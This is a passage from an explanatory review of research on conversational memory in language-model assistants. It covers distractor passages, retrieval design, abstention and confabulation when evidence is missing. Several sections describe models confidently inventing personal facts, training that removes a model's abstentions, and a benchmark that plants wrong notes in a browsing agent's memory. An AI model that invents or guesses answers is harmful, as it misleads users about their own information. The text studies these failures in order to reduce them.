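|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | No | 58.2% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| Single round | Yes | 64.4% | 78.4% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Whole session | No | 70.6% | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| Whole session | Yes | 73.2% | 86.2% | 71.4% | 70.0% |

Whole sessions have higher recall than rounds at the same k because five sessions contain far more text than five rounds, and it is easier to pick the right five out of 500 sessions than out of the thousands of rounds they contain. When Wu and colleagues compared the two at equal amounts of retrieved text, GPT-4o gave clearly better answers with rounds, which supports the advice to store small pieces. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did about equally well with either.

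The smaller model's results also show that better recall doesn't guarantee better answers. With whole sessions and no added facts, retrieving ten results instead of five lowered its accuracy from 52.4% to 46.4%, even though the prompt contained more of the evidence. Its accuracy fell sharply once the retrieved text exceeded about 3,000 tokens, while GPT-4o could still benefit from more than 20,000.

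Adding facts to the keys raised recall in all four comparisons. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 9.4%, which is relative and amounts to about 6.5 percentage points. The original text has to stay in the key too. With rounds, searching by the facts alone lowered top-5 recall from 58.2% to 53.0%, and searching by key phrases alone lowered it to 28.2%. In the altered pottery case, an added fact such as "user has started birdwatching" would probably raise the right session in the ranking, but the fact "user's sister: pottery class as a gift" might raise the gift chat too. Recall doesn't measure this, because it counts only the evidence found, and it is undefined for a question that has no evidence.

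For questions about time, Wu and colleagues indexed each item by the dates of the events it mentions. A language model then inferred a range of dates from the question, and the search dropped items outside it. When GPT-4o chose the range, recall rose by an average of 6.8% for sessions and 11.3% for rounds, in relative terms. Most of the gain for rounds came from one setting, in which top-10 recall with added facts rose from 55.0% to 72.2%. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the range, recall fell in seven of the eight settings, because the small model often invented a range or missed the clue in the question. A wrong range removes the evidence from the results, whereas a poor similarity score only ranks it lower. For the hobby question, a correct range would drop a gift chat about a class in December but keep one about a class in April.

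### Plain search against complex memory systems

All of these improvements still search the original conversations. Many newer systems replace that design with extracted facts, summaries, graphs of linked memories or repeated searches. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether these additions help. Its plain system, RAW-RAG, cuts the history into overlapping 256-token pieces and takes the 128 most similar to the question. A reranker then reads the question together with each piece and keeps the best 15. No language model rewrites the text before the answer model reads it.

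RAW-RAG came first among the compared memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and answer model. On LongMemEval it led by 0.13 points, less than one question in 500, which is effectively a tie. On MemoryAgentBench, a mixed set of memory tasks, it led by 4.48 points with one answer model and 5.53 with another. It lost only on MEME, a benchmark about facts that change and depend on one another, where MemMachine, which also keeps the original conversations, beat it by 1.52 points with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

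*MemFail* seems to show the opposite, but its plain baseline stores each conversation as one item and has no reranker. That baseline rarely beat all of the memory systems on a task, and did worst on tasks that need several facts. In a review of 14 earlier studies, Bao and colleagues found that several had compared their systems with similarly weak versions of plain search, using large pieces, few results or no reranker. In their own tests on MemoryAgentBench, removing the reranker lowered the score by 3.92 points, and returning only one piece lowered it by 11.73. Piece sizes from 128 to 1,024 tokens gave about the same total. The two studies are compatible if "plain search" covers designs of very different quality.

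Bao and colleagues attribute RAW-RAG's results mainly to the evidence it supplies. They define coverage as the share of questions for which the retrieved text is sufficient. RAW-RAG had the highest coverage on both benchmarks where they measured it, but its coverage was only 76.35% on MEME and 45.29% on MemoryAgentBench. It often retrieved only part of the evidence. On MEME questions about changing facts, its results contained the required value 90.5% of the time, but both the value and the steps that establish it only 56.4% of the time.

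The comparison is less informative about questions with no answer. Bao and colleagues left out LoCoMo's adversarial questions. They used all 500 LongMemEval questions, including the 30 that call for abstention, but broke the results down only by the six types of ordinary question, so the scores don't show how often RAW-RAG correctly declined to answer. MEME's invalidation questions test a related ability, which is noticing that an earlier fact no longer holds because of a later change. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAW-RAG scored 18.46% on these questions, while the same model scored 91.54% when given only the relevant evidence. When the model was given the entire history, so that no evidence was missing, it still scored only 23.85%. Missing evidence therefore can't fully explain the low scores, and the surrounding text probably contributes to them.

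## Which irrelevant text misleads a model most

Retrieved text that doesn't help answer a question can still change the answer. In an early test, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school math word problems that language models could already solve and made many versions of each, adding one sentence that did not affect the solution. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so she spends $48 a year. The researchers added that Maria's neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one type of prompt, the model answered that Maria buys soap every 10 months and spends $960 a year.

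With a prompt that showed step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Accuracy on the altered problems was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was about someone connected to a person in the problem, such as "Jeanne's sister", than when it was about a stranger (68.3% against 76.6%). A second model, text-davinci-003, showed a smaller gap for topic (63.3% against 72.9%) and almost none for people. The gift chat in the pottery case is both on the question's topic and about the user's sister.

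In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found the same weakness using artificial problems, which let them control the distractors precisely. Irrelevant text led models to choose wrong steps and make arithmetic mistakes.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-13B factual questions, each with a passage retrieved for a different question. Its accuracy fell by more than 10 points on average compared with having no passage. They then examined questions that the model answered correctly without a passage but wrongly with one. For questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of these cases when the passage was a low-ranked search result for the same question, and in 37% when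 it came from a different question. A related passage can therefore do harm by supplying a wrong answer to copy, while an unrelated one more often causes errors in some other way.

By contrast, Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) found that related but irrelevant passages lowered answer quality and random ones did not, according to *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025). Yoran and colleagues' prompt may explain part of the disagreement over random passages. It included worked examples with retrieved passages, and they found that such examples made the model rely too much on irrelevant text.

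### A score for distraction

Instead of sorting passages into random and distracting, Amiraz and colleagues give each one a score. They show a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer only from the passage or write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect (DE) is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

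If a model reads the hobby question with the gift chat and gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, the chat's distracting effect is 0.7. With a chat about a tax return, the probability might be 0.98, and the effect would be only 0.02. The software reads the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" directly, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

This is close to the central case of confabulation, in which the prompt contains related text but no answer. One weakness of the score is that a model that ignores the instruction and answers from parametric knowledge will get a high score on any passage. Falcon-3-3B, one of the smallest models tested, often failed to abstain whatever the passage contained. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question. The problem should be smaller for the hobby question, which parametric knowledge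 can't answer.

Amiraz and colleagues used 4,700 questions from four public collections and searched Wikipedia for passages, removing any that contained or implied the correct answer. They tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The rankings of passages from most to least distracting were largely similar across models, as measured by the correlation between them. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. That is true of the rankings, but the size of the effect can differ greatly between models.

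### Better search can return worse distractors

On average, the irrelevant passages that search ranked highest were the most distracting, and the effect declined steadily further down the list. With a reranker added, the irrelevant passages in the top five were more distracting on average. Amiraz and colleagues argue that a passage has to look like an answer to get past both the search and the reranker, and that this resemblance then misleads the answer model.

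A reranker is still useful when the store contains the evidence, because it can move that evidence up the list. Removing the reranker from RAW-RAG, the plain search system described above, lowered its score. But when the store has no evidence, a reranker that must return a fixed number of items can only return distractors, and it tends to return the most misleading ones. A search improvement that helps in the altered pottery case could therefore make confabulation more likely in the original one.

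To find out what kind of content misleads, Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of irrelevant passage. One type discusses a closely related subject. The other three mention a wrong answer, either in a hypothetical situation, as an uncertain possibility, or to deny it. On average, passages that presented the wrong answer as a possibility were the most distracting, and those on a related subject were the least.

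Their example of a related subject resembles the pottery case. The question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the passage gives the birth date of his son Robert. That is the right kind of fact about the wrong family member, but the passage gives his full name. A chat in which the user says "I'd like to book a pottery class" and mentions the sister several messages later would be harder to read correctly.

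A wrong answer can mislead a model even when the passage says it is wrong. For the question of which movie has the song "On the Road Again", the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A generated passage mentions that many people believe Willie Nelson's song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, "though it's not actually correct". Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II", even though its prompt also contained a passage with the right film. When the misleading passage was replaced with one about other Nelson songs in other films, the model answered correctly.

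The distracting effect of the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage was above 0.96 for all three models with 3 billion parameters, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the three with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger models seem to have made better use of the warning in the text.

Some passages contain no such warning. Another question is when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005, but a retrieved passage gives September 29, 2007 as the date when episodes dubbed by the company Funimation began there. It doesn't mention the earlier broadcasts, so a reader with only this passage could easily take 2007 as the answer. The passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 on all seven models, including the largest. A memory system can create the same problem by retrieving a chat about the user's second pottery course but not the one about the first.

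### A distractor beside the evidence

Amiraz and colleagues next tested whether distractors do harm when the prompt also includes a passage containing the answer. They paired that passage with either a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8) and averaged the results over both orders. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Model | Evidence only | With weak distractor | With hard distractor | Loss from hard distractor |
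|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 points |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 points |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 points |

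The hard distractor reduced every model's performance more than the weak one did. Within each family, the larger models lost less performance, but Llama-3.3-70B still lost about half as much as the 3-billion-parameter version. The comparison also supports the score, because Amiraz and colleagues measured it without any evidence in the prompt and it still predicted the harm when evidence was present. They then used hard distractors to train more resistant models.

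All these questions are about encyclopedic facts, so a model may be able to reject a wrong passage using what it learned in training, but it can't do that for a question about a user's hobby. The passages are also shorter than many past conversations, which can run for many turns and whose relevance may depend on a single detail several messages back.

### Sessions that share words but not a purpose

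*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) uses whole conversations as distractors. Its 1,717 questions are based on simulated histories in five areas: coursework, personal finance, mental wellness, fitness and the analysis of company reports. A history contains about 60 to 70 sessions and 120,000 tokens on average, and the evidence is typically in three to six of those sessions. The questions require long answers, such as the full progression of exercises, sets and repetitions in one user's workouts and knee rehabilitation.

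To create each distractor, a language model first reads an evidence session and proposes a conversation with a different subject and purpose, along with 5 to 10 words or phrases that both should contain. It then writes the conversation, using the shared words naturally but making the new subject obvious. The conversation must not copy or contradict the evidence.

In one example, a runner asks how their body responded as their long runs increased. The distractor mentions a 2.5-hour run, but that run is a field test of a robotic vehicle with voltage problems. In another, a user who freezes during therapy asks for a plan for when it happens. The distractor is about a rescue dog that freezes at the vet. Like the gift chat, it describes the right kind of event happening to someone other than the user.

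Since there is no single correct wording for such long answers, Qing and colleagues compare each one with a reference. The answer model writes the reference from the evidence sessions alone, and they fix its score at 10. The same model then answers from whatever the memory system retrieves, and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, score that answer from 1 to 10. They look for wrong facts, omissions, inventions, changes of meaning and unsupported inferences, and one severe fault limits the whole score. If s is the average score, the normalized score is

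(s − 1) / 9 × 100

An average of 5.5, for example, becomes 50.

To separate distraction from missed evidence, Qing and colleagues put all the evidence sessions in the prompt and added other sessions in random order. Some runs used the look-alike distractors and others used unrelated sessions from the other areas. The table shows normalized scores for three sizes of answer model.

| Answer model | 10 unrelated sessions | 10 look-alike sessions | 40 look-alike sessions |
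|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 |

The first few distractors caused most of the damage. Qing and colleagues estimate that about two look-alike sessions were enough to lower the score by a quarter, even for Qwen3-Max. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between look-alike and unrelated sessions, because the starting score of 100 comes from a light paraphrase of the reference, not from a new answer written without distractors. Some of the first drop may therefore reflect harmless differences, such as a plan that is equally good but organized differently. These differences should affect both kinds of session about equally, so they can't easily explain why look-alikes did more harm.

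Similarity also mattered less as the prompt filled up, and large amounts of unrelated text can evidently do nearly as much harm as look-alikes. With 40 unrelated sessions, Qwen3-Max scored around 57 to 60, at most about 3 points better than with 40 look-alikes.

In the main test, where each system had to search the full history, plain search over the original conversations scored about 59 with each of three embedding models, while Mem0, which stores extracted facts, scored 17.3. This comparison favors systems that keep the original text, because Qing and colleagues included only questions whose answers got worse when they removed evidence sessions. Even when plain search retrieved at least 80% of the evidence sessions, 53% of the mental-wellness answers scored 6 or lower, meaning they had at least one clear fault.

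Two of Mem0's failures show that a distractor can lead a model either to invent an answer or to fail to give one. A student asked for a summary of their AI assignments, including a dataset on kidney disease and an exercise involving slime. Mem0 retrieved a memory about a short story called "Equation of a Slime", and the model described the story, including its biochemist hero with kidney disease, as part of the coursework. Another user wanted a plan for their family's cash flow. Mem0 retrieved memories about managing money in a board game, and the model replied that it could not make a real financial plan from them. The second reply invents nothing, but it omits the user's real finances, which were in the history. UTILMEM's main score combines these two kinds of error, so it doesn't measure the rate of confabulation alone.

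### Do newer models resist better?

Irrelevant text still misleads newer models, although the loss of accuracy can be small when the distractors are ordinary documents. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals. They gave each model the source document alone, then with two or four documents on a similar topic, then with two or four random ones. They took the random documents from the similar-topic distractors for other questions, which kept the two groups close in length. The table shows the models' accuracy.

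| Model | Source only | 2 related | 2 random | 4 related | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Related documents hurt gpt-5-mini's performance more than random ones did, both with two documents and with four. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the two sizes (p = 0.016). Grok-4.3 lost a statistically significant 6.2 points with four related documents, but did slightly better with two related documents than with two random ones. Gemini-3.5-flash barely changed. Each result comes from a single run, and the related documents contained somewhat more text than the random ones, so chance or length could partly explain the small differences.

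These losses are mostly smaller than those from Amiraz and colleagues' hard distractors, but newer models are only one possible reason, because the studies also chose their distractors differently. Amiraz and colleagues chose hard passages that had already misled a model, whereas Luo and colleagues chose documents by topic and removed those likely to contain the answer. The weak distractors, which lowered the older models' scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points, may be a better comparison. MUDDLE also doesn't measure how often the newer models would invent an answer if the evidence were missing, because the source document was always in the prompt. None of the models in these studies is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

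### Accurate memories and wrong ones

Two unrelated groups published benchmarks called *MemTrapBench* in the summer of 2026. The one by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tests whether earlier conversations make a model worse at tasks it can do without them. In most of its 1,050 cases, the memories are accurate and related to the new task but should not determine the answer. For example, the user and assistant solved earlier number puzzles with basic arithmetic, but the new puzzle requires a factorial. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 85.2% without memory, 60.7% with the full history and 71.2% with the best of four memory systems. Qwen3-30B fell from 81.8% without memory to 71.0% with the full history, its best result with any form of memory.

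Wang and colleagues also wrote control histories with the same subject matter but without the trap. In one pair, both histories say that epinephrine is dangerous for a particular child with a rare condition. The new question is about a different, healthy child with a severe reaction to a bee sting, for which epinephrine is the standard treatment. In the trap version, the user had angrily insulted the assistant for recommending the drug for the first child, and the model then withheld it from the second. Across cases of this type, correctness was 92.3% without memory, 91.1% with the calm history and 66.4% with the angry one, so the medical fact about another patient did little harm by itself. These cases are deliberate traps, so the scores don't estimate how often memory causes such errors in ordinary use.

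The other MemTrapBench, from *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026), has 231 tasks for AI agents that operate a web browser. Before each task, the agent receives a note presented as past experience. A note from a different task on the same website changed the success rate by less than 3 points. A note that gave plausible but wrong directions for the current task lowered it by 9.5 to 26.0 points.

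Stronger agents lost more in absolute terms, as Chen and colleagues emphasize. Gemini-3-Flash, which had the highest success rate without notes (32.9%), also had the largest drop. But it lost 79% of its original success rate, while the three weaker models lost between 88% and 94% of theirs. Proportionally, the strongest model was slightly less affected, though it still failed most of the tasks it could otherwise do.

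A wrong note gives direct but incorrect guidance on the task, so it is more like a false fact in the memory store than like the gift chat. The note from another task is closer to irrelevant text, and it may have done so little harm because it contained no step that the agent could mistake for the next one. The gift chat is more dangerous than that note because it contains an activity that fits the question.

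## Why models answer when they should say they do not know

An answer model can decline to answer even when its prompt contains misleading text. Given only the gift chat, for example, it can reply that it has no record of a hobby. Joren and colleagues, who defined sufficient context, measured how often models decline.

Four models received 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, where many questions require combining several facts. Each question came with up to 6,000 tokens of text. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the text as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and an LLM judge classed each reply as correct, wrong or abstaining. The text was insufficient for about 23% of the FreshQA questions, 55% of the MuSiQue questions and 56% of the HotpotQA questions. The table shows the share of correct replies.

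| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

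Every model did better with sufficient text. Without it, the three larger models still answered 33–61% of the questions correctly, though Joren and colleagues give the range as 35–62%.

They also tested models on 115 hand-labelled pairs of questions and texts. They made this set difficult by including text closely related to the question even when it lacked the answer, so the set resembles the pottery case more than the larger datasets do. The next table covers the 52 pairs with insufficient text.

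| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

Every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly, so these models can abstain. But when they did answer, they were usually wrong. Only GPT-4o gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 of the 52 questions and got 21 wrong. With so few questions, small differences between models could be due to chance.

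Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less often when they receive retrieved text. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this fall, which they call paradoxical, is desirable because the text makes many of the questions answerable. Wrong answers given when the text is insufficient are better evidence of a problem than the fall itself.

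### Checking the figure for Gemma

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two members of the same team, report an often-quoted result in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*: Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. They don't name the dataset, but it was probably MuSiQue, which had 277 questions with insufficient text, so 183 wrong answers would give 66.1%. On HotpotQA, Gemma got 37.9% of such questions right, so it can't have got more than 62.1% wrong. FreshQA had 102 such questions, and no whole number of them comes to 66.1%.

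The 10.2% is a share of all 500 questions, or 51 wrong answers, while the 66.1% is a share of only the 277 questions with insufficient text, and those questions may be harder. But even if all 51 wrong answers were to those 277 questions, the error rate on them without context would have been only 18.4%, so the difference in question sets can't explain the increase.

Still, 66.1% is a poor estimate of the typical rate. Even with sufficient text, Gemma answered only 23.3% of MuSiQue questions correctly. On the hand-labelled set, its error rate with insufficient text was about half as high as on MuSiQue.

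### Right answers without evidence

The models' correct answers without sufficient text may not justify letting an assistant guess. Joren and colleagues examined these answers and concluded that most came from parametric knowledge. In other cases, the text supplied part of the answer and the model's parametric knowledge supplied the rest. For example, one question was about the role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role must come from what the model learned in training.

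None of this helps with the hobby question, because the model has no parametric knowledge of the user and could only answer correctly by luck. Joren and colleagues also found luck among the correct answers. Some questions had only two possible answers, and others were ambiguous but the model guessed the intended meaning. The 35–62% figure is therefore almost useless for estimating how often a guess about a user would be right.

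Joren and colleagues advise against designing a system to abstain whenever the retrieved text is insufficient, because it would lose many correct answers. That objection is much weaker for personal facts, since there are few correct answers to lose.

### Newer tests

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, ran a related experiment on three smaller models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment paired each of 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, with different sets of five passages. In one version, all five passages ranked highly in a search but lacked the answer, like the gift chat. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the text was insufficient, they answered at most 3% of these questions.

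In another version, Setiawan changed the answer in one passage to a plausible but wrong one, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. With the same instruction, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers gave the planted name. The instruction helps little here because the altered passage, like a false fact in a memory store, contains enough information to answer the question, but that information is wrong.

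The 3% looks much better than the error rates Joren and colleagues found, but the reply format probably helped. Each reply had to include a "decision" field set to either "answer" or "abstain". Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence even when the prompt included no guidance on when to abstain. A chat assistant normally writes free text, without a field that lists abstaining as an option. Setiawan also cites RefusalBench, a 2026 benchmark by Muhamed and colleagues, on which refusal accuracy was below 50% for questions with several documents.

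Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a higher rate of unsupported answers than Setiawan did. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. All ten are small, so the results can't show how often the strongest assistants of late 2026 make the same mistake.

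### The question assumes an answer

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these failures, and more than one may be right. The simplest is that the hobby question presupposes that there was a hobby and that the user mentioned it. A model that accepts both assumptions only has to find the name of an activity.

A test with medical questions is consistent with this. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the correct answer from a list of options and included an "insufficient information" option. Even the better models chose that option in fewer than 40% of cases. A multiple-choice question implies that one of its options is right, and the models may have accepted that. The paper attributes the result to models being trained mostly on tasks that have a correct answer, but the result fits both explanations.

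A more direct test, which none of these studies includes, would change only the presupposition. A researcher could give a model the same gift chat and ask either the original question or "Have I ever told you about taking up a hobby?" If the model named pottery more often when asked the original question, the wording would be at least part of the cause.

### Related text makes a subject seem familiar

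Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident, even if it doesn't answer the question. Gemma's results on MuSiQue fit this idea, since it made far more errors with insufficient text than with none. The distracting effect that Amiraz and colleagues measured also fits, because the passages that search ranked highest were the most likely to stop models from abstaining. But according to Setiawan, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues found that replacing the evidence with irrelevant material sometimes improved abstention.

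Ha and colleagues found similar evidence in conversational memory. Retrieving more memories raised average accuracy on LoCoMo but lowered it on the adversarial questions. They think the weakly relevant memories discouraged the model from abstaining.

The amount of text may matter too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 35 models and reports each one's lowest fabrication rate across the settings tested. When the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate rose from 1.19% to 3.19% for GLM 4.5, the best performer, and from 3.37% to 12.43% for the smaller GLM 4.5 Air. Rates rose for most other models too, though a few did slightly better with the longer text. Longer text usually contains more related material, but it is also harder to search for a missing fact, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

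Setiawan's results limit this explanation. The passages in the missing-evidence version were closely related to the questions, yet the models almost always abstained. Related text may make a model more likely to answer, but a clear instruction and a visible way to abstain can apparently offset much of that effect.

### Training and grading reward guesses

Models may also guess because training and evaluation tend to reward guessing over admitting that they do not know. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues for this argument. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

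Some memory benchmarks include unanswerable questions, but often too few to change this incentive. Let u be the share of questions with no answer, and p the probability that a guess is right when there is an answer. Suppose that the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. If it always guesses, its expected score is p(1 − u), and if it always abstains, its score is u. Guessing is better when

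p > u / (1 − u)

In LongMemEval, 30 of the 500 questions call for abstention, so u is 0.06, and guessing is better than abstaining if p is above about 6.4%. When an evaluation leaves out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, u is 0, and guessing is better if it has any chance of being right.

A model that can partly tell the questions apart will do better than either rule, but the incentive to answer remains. If a change made a system abstain on all 30 of LongMemEval's unanswerable questions, but also on 31 questions it used to answer correctly, its total score would fall. A test can reduce the incentive by penalizing wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses w points, a guess on an ordinary question is worthwhile only when p, the chance that it is right, is above w / (1 + w), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

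Joren and colleagues provide some direct evidence that training can stop a model from abstaining. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, always giving the correct answer as the target, even when the text didn't support it. Before this training, the model abstained on 11.8% of the test questions from MuSiQue and 9.2% of those from HotpotQA. Afterwards it never abstained, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6% on MuSiQue and from 44.2% to 56.6% on HotpotQA.

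Even with a fifth of the training answers replaced by "I don't know", the trained model abstained on no more than 2.2% of test questions. The experiment used one small model, and the training was unstable. Still, abstention disappeared on both datasets after training only on examples that answered every question.

Rewards for guessing can explain why models tend to answer in general, but not why a chat about a gift makes an answer more likely than a chat about a tax return would, so related text must also contribute.

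### Familiar names and refusal by default

Interpretability researchers look for the cause in a model's internal activity. They call a pattern in that activity a feature if it corresponds to a recognizable concept. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default when someone asks it for a fact, and that features for familiar names suppress the refusal. This would explain errors about people whose names the model recognizes but about whom it has little information, because the name would suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact.

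Researchers have since changed how often a model abstains by altering features of this kind. *Does the Model Use the Feature?: Separating Steering from Mechanism in LLMs* (2026) reports that strengthening a feature for unknown names raised abstentions from 132 to 316 on a set of 400 questions. Abstentions rose for all four types of name tested, by between 42 percentage points for songs and 52 for movies. But this doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the feature.

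Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. The researchers recorded the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for 64 such pairs and calculated the average difference in activity between the real and invented names. Adding this difference to the activity in the model's middle layers made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often.

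They did the same for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The difference they calculated for one kind of question also affected abstention on the others, so models may have a partly shared mechanism for declining to answer. This makes it more plausible that insufficient text could trigger the same mechanism.

However, these experiments changed the names in questions, not the retrieved text, and the model's familiarity with a name came from training. In the pottery case, the user's question contains no name, and the prompt contains all the model's information about the user. The experiments therefore don't show that the gift chat makes the user's hobbies look familiar and so suppresses a refusal. One test would be to ask the hobby question with the gift chat, the tax chat and no chat, and check whether the familiarity features respond most strongly to the gift chat.

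### Abstention signals that come too late

Nguyen and colleagues did study supplied text. They used three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, which includes passages that don't answer the question; MuSiQue with a supporting document removed; and KUQ, a set of questions with no definite answer. Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues used these scores to define a margin:

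Δ = z_c − z_a

Here z_c is the highest score among tokens that would start an answer, and z_a is the highest among tokens that would start an abstention, such as "I don't know". The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more and towards abstaining if Δ is negative. The margin Δ correctly predicted whether the full reply would be an answer or an abstention in 97.6% of cases.

The margin also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If one of each were picked at random, the answerable question would have the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. But the margin favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models had signals that the question was unanswerable but did not act on them.

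To find where this happens, the researchers calculated how much each part of a model raised or lowered the margin. They also attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure were the ones that mattered for the decision, and they made up a median of 5.2% of the model's parts.

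The parts that favored answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Even when a model correctly abstained, its internal activity increasingly favored answering through about the first 80% of its layers, then shifted sharply towards abstaining. When models wrongly answered, this late shift was too weak. Making the parts that favored abstaining up to three times as strong reduced the rate of wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

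The labels for the two groups of parts are a simplification. Removing the parts that favored answering mostly made the models abstain less, the opposite of what their label suggests. These parts also help a model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so they can't simply be removed.

These results also differ from the account by Lindsey and colleagues, in which the model refuses by default and familiarity suppresses the refusal. Nguyen and colleagues instead found an early lean towards answering and a late correction. The two groups studied different models and questions, so both could be right. Nguyen and colleagues show that a similar failure occurs with supplied text, but they do not show that features for familiar names cause it. Their average of 27% also includes the KUQ questions, which come without text.

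### Inventing an answer without a source

Ha and colleagues describe three ways a model can invent an answer that has no source in the memory store or the retrieved text while writing a reply. They illustrate these with examples from the instructions they gave to the model that labelled errors, not with observed replies.

In one type of failure, the model substitutes general knowledge for personal information. For example, when a user asks for their own favorite book and the search finds nothing relevant, the model names *Atomic Habits*, a popular book from its training data. In another, the model does not detect that it lacks the information. When a user asks how many siblings they have and the search returns nothing, the model confidently replies that they have two.

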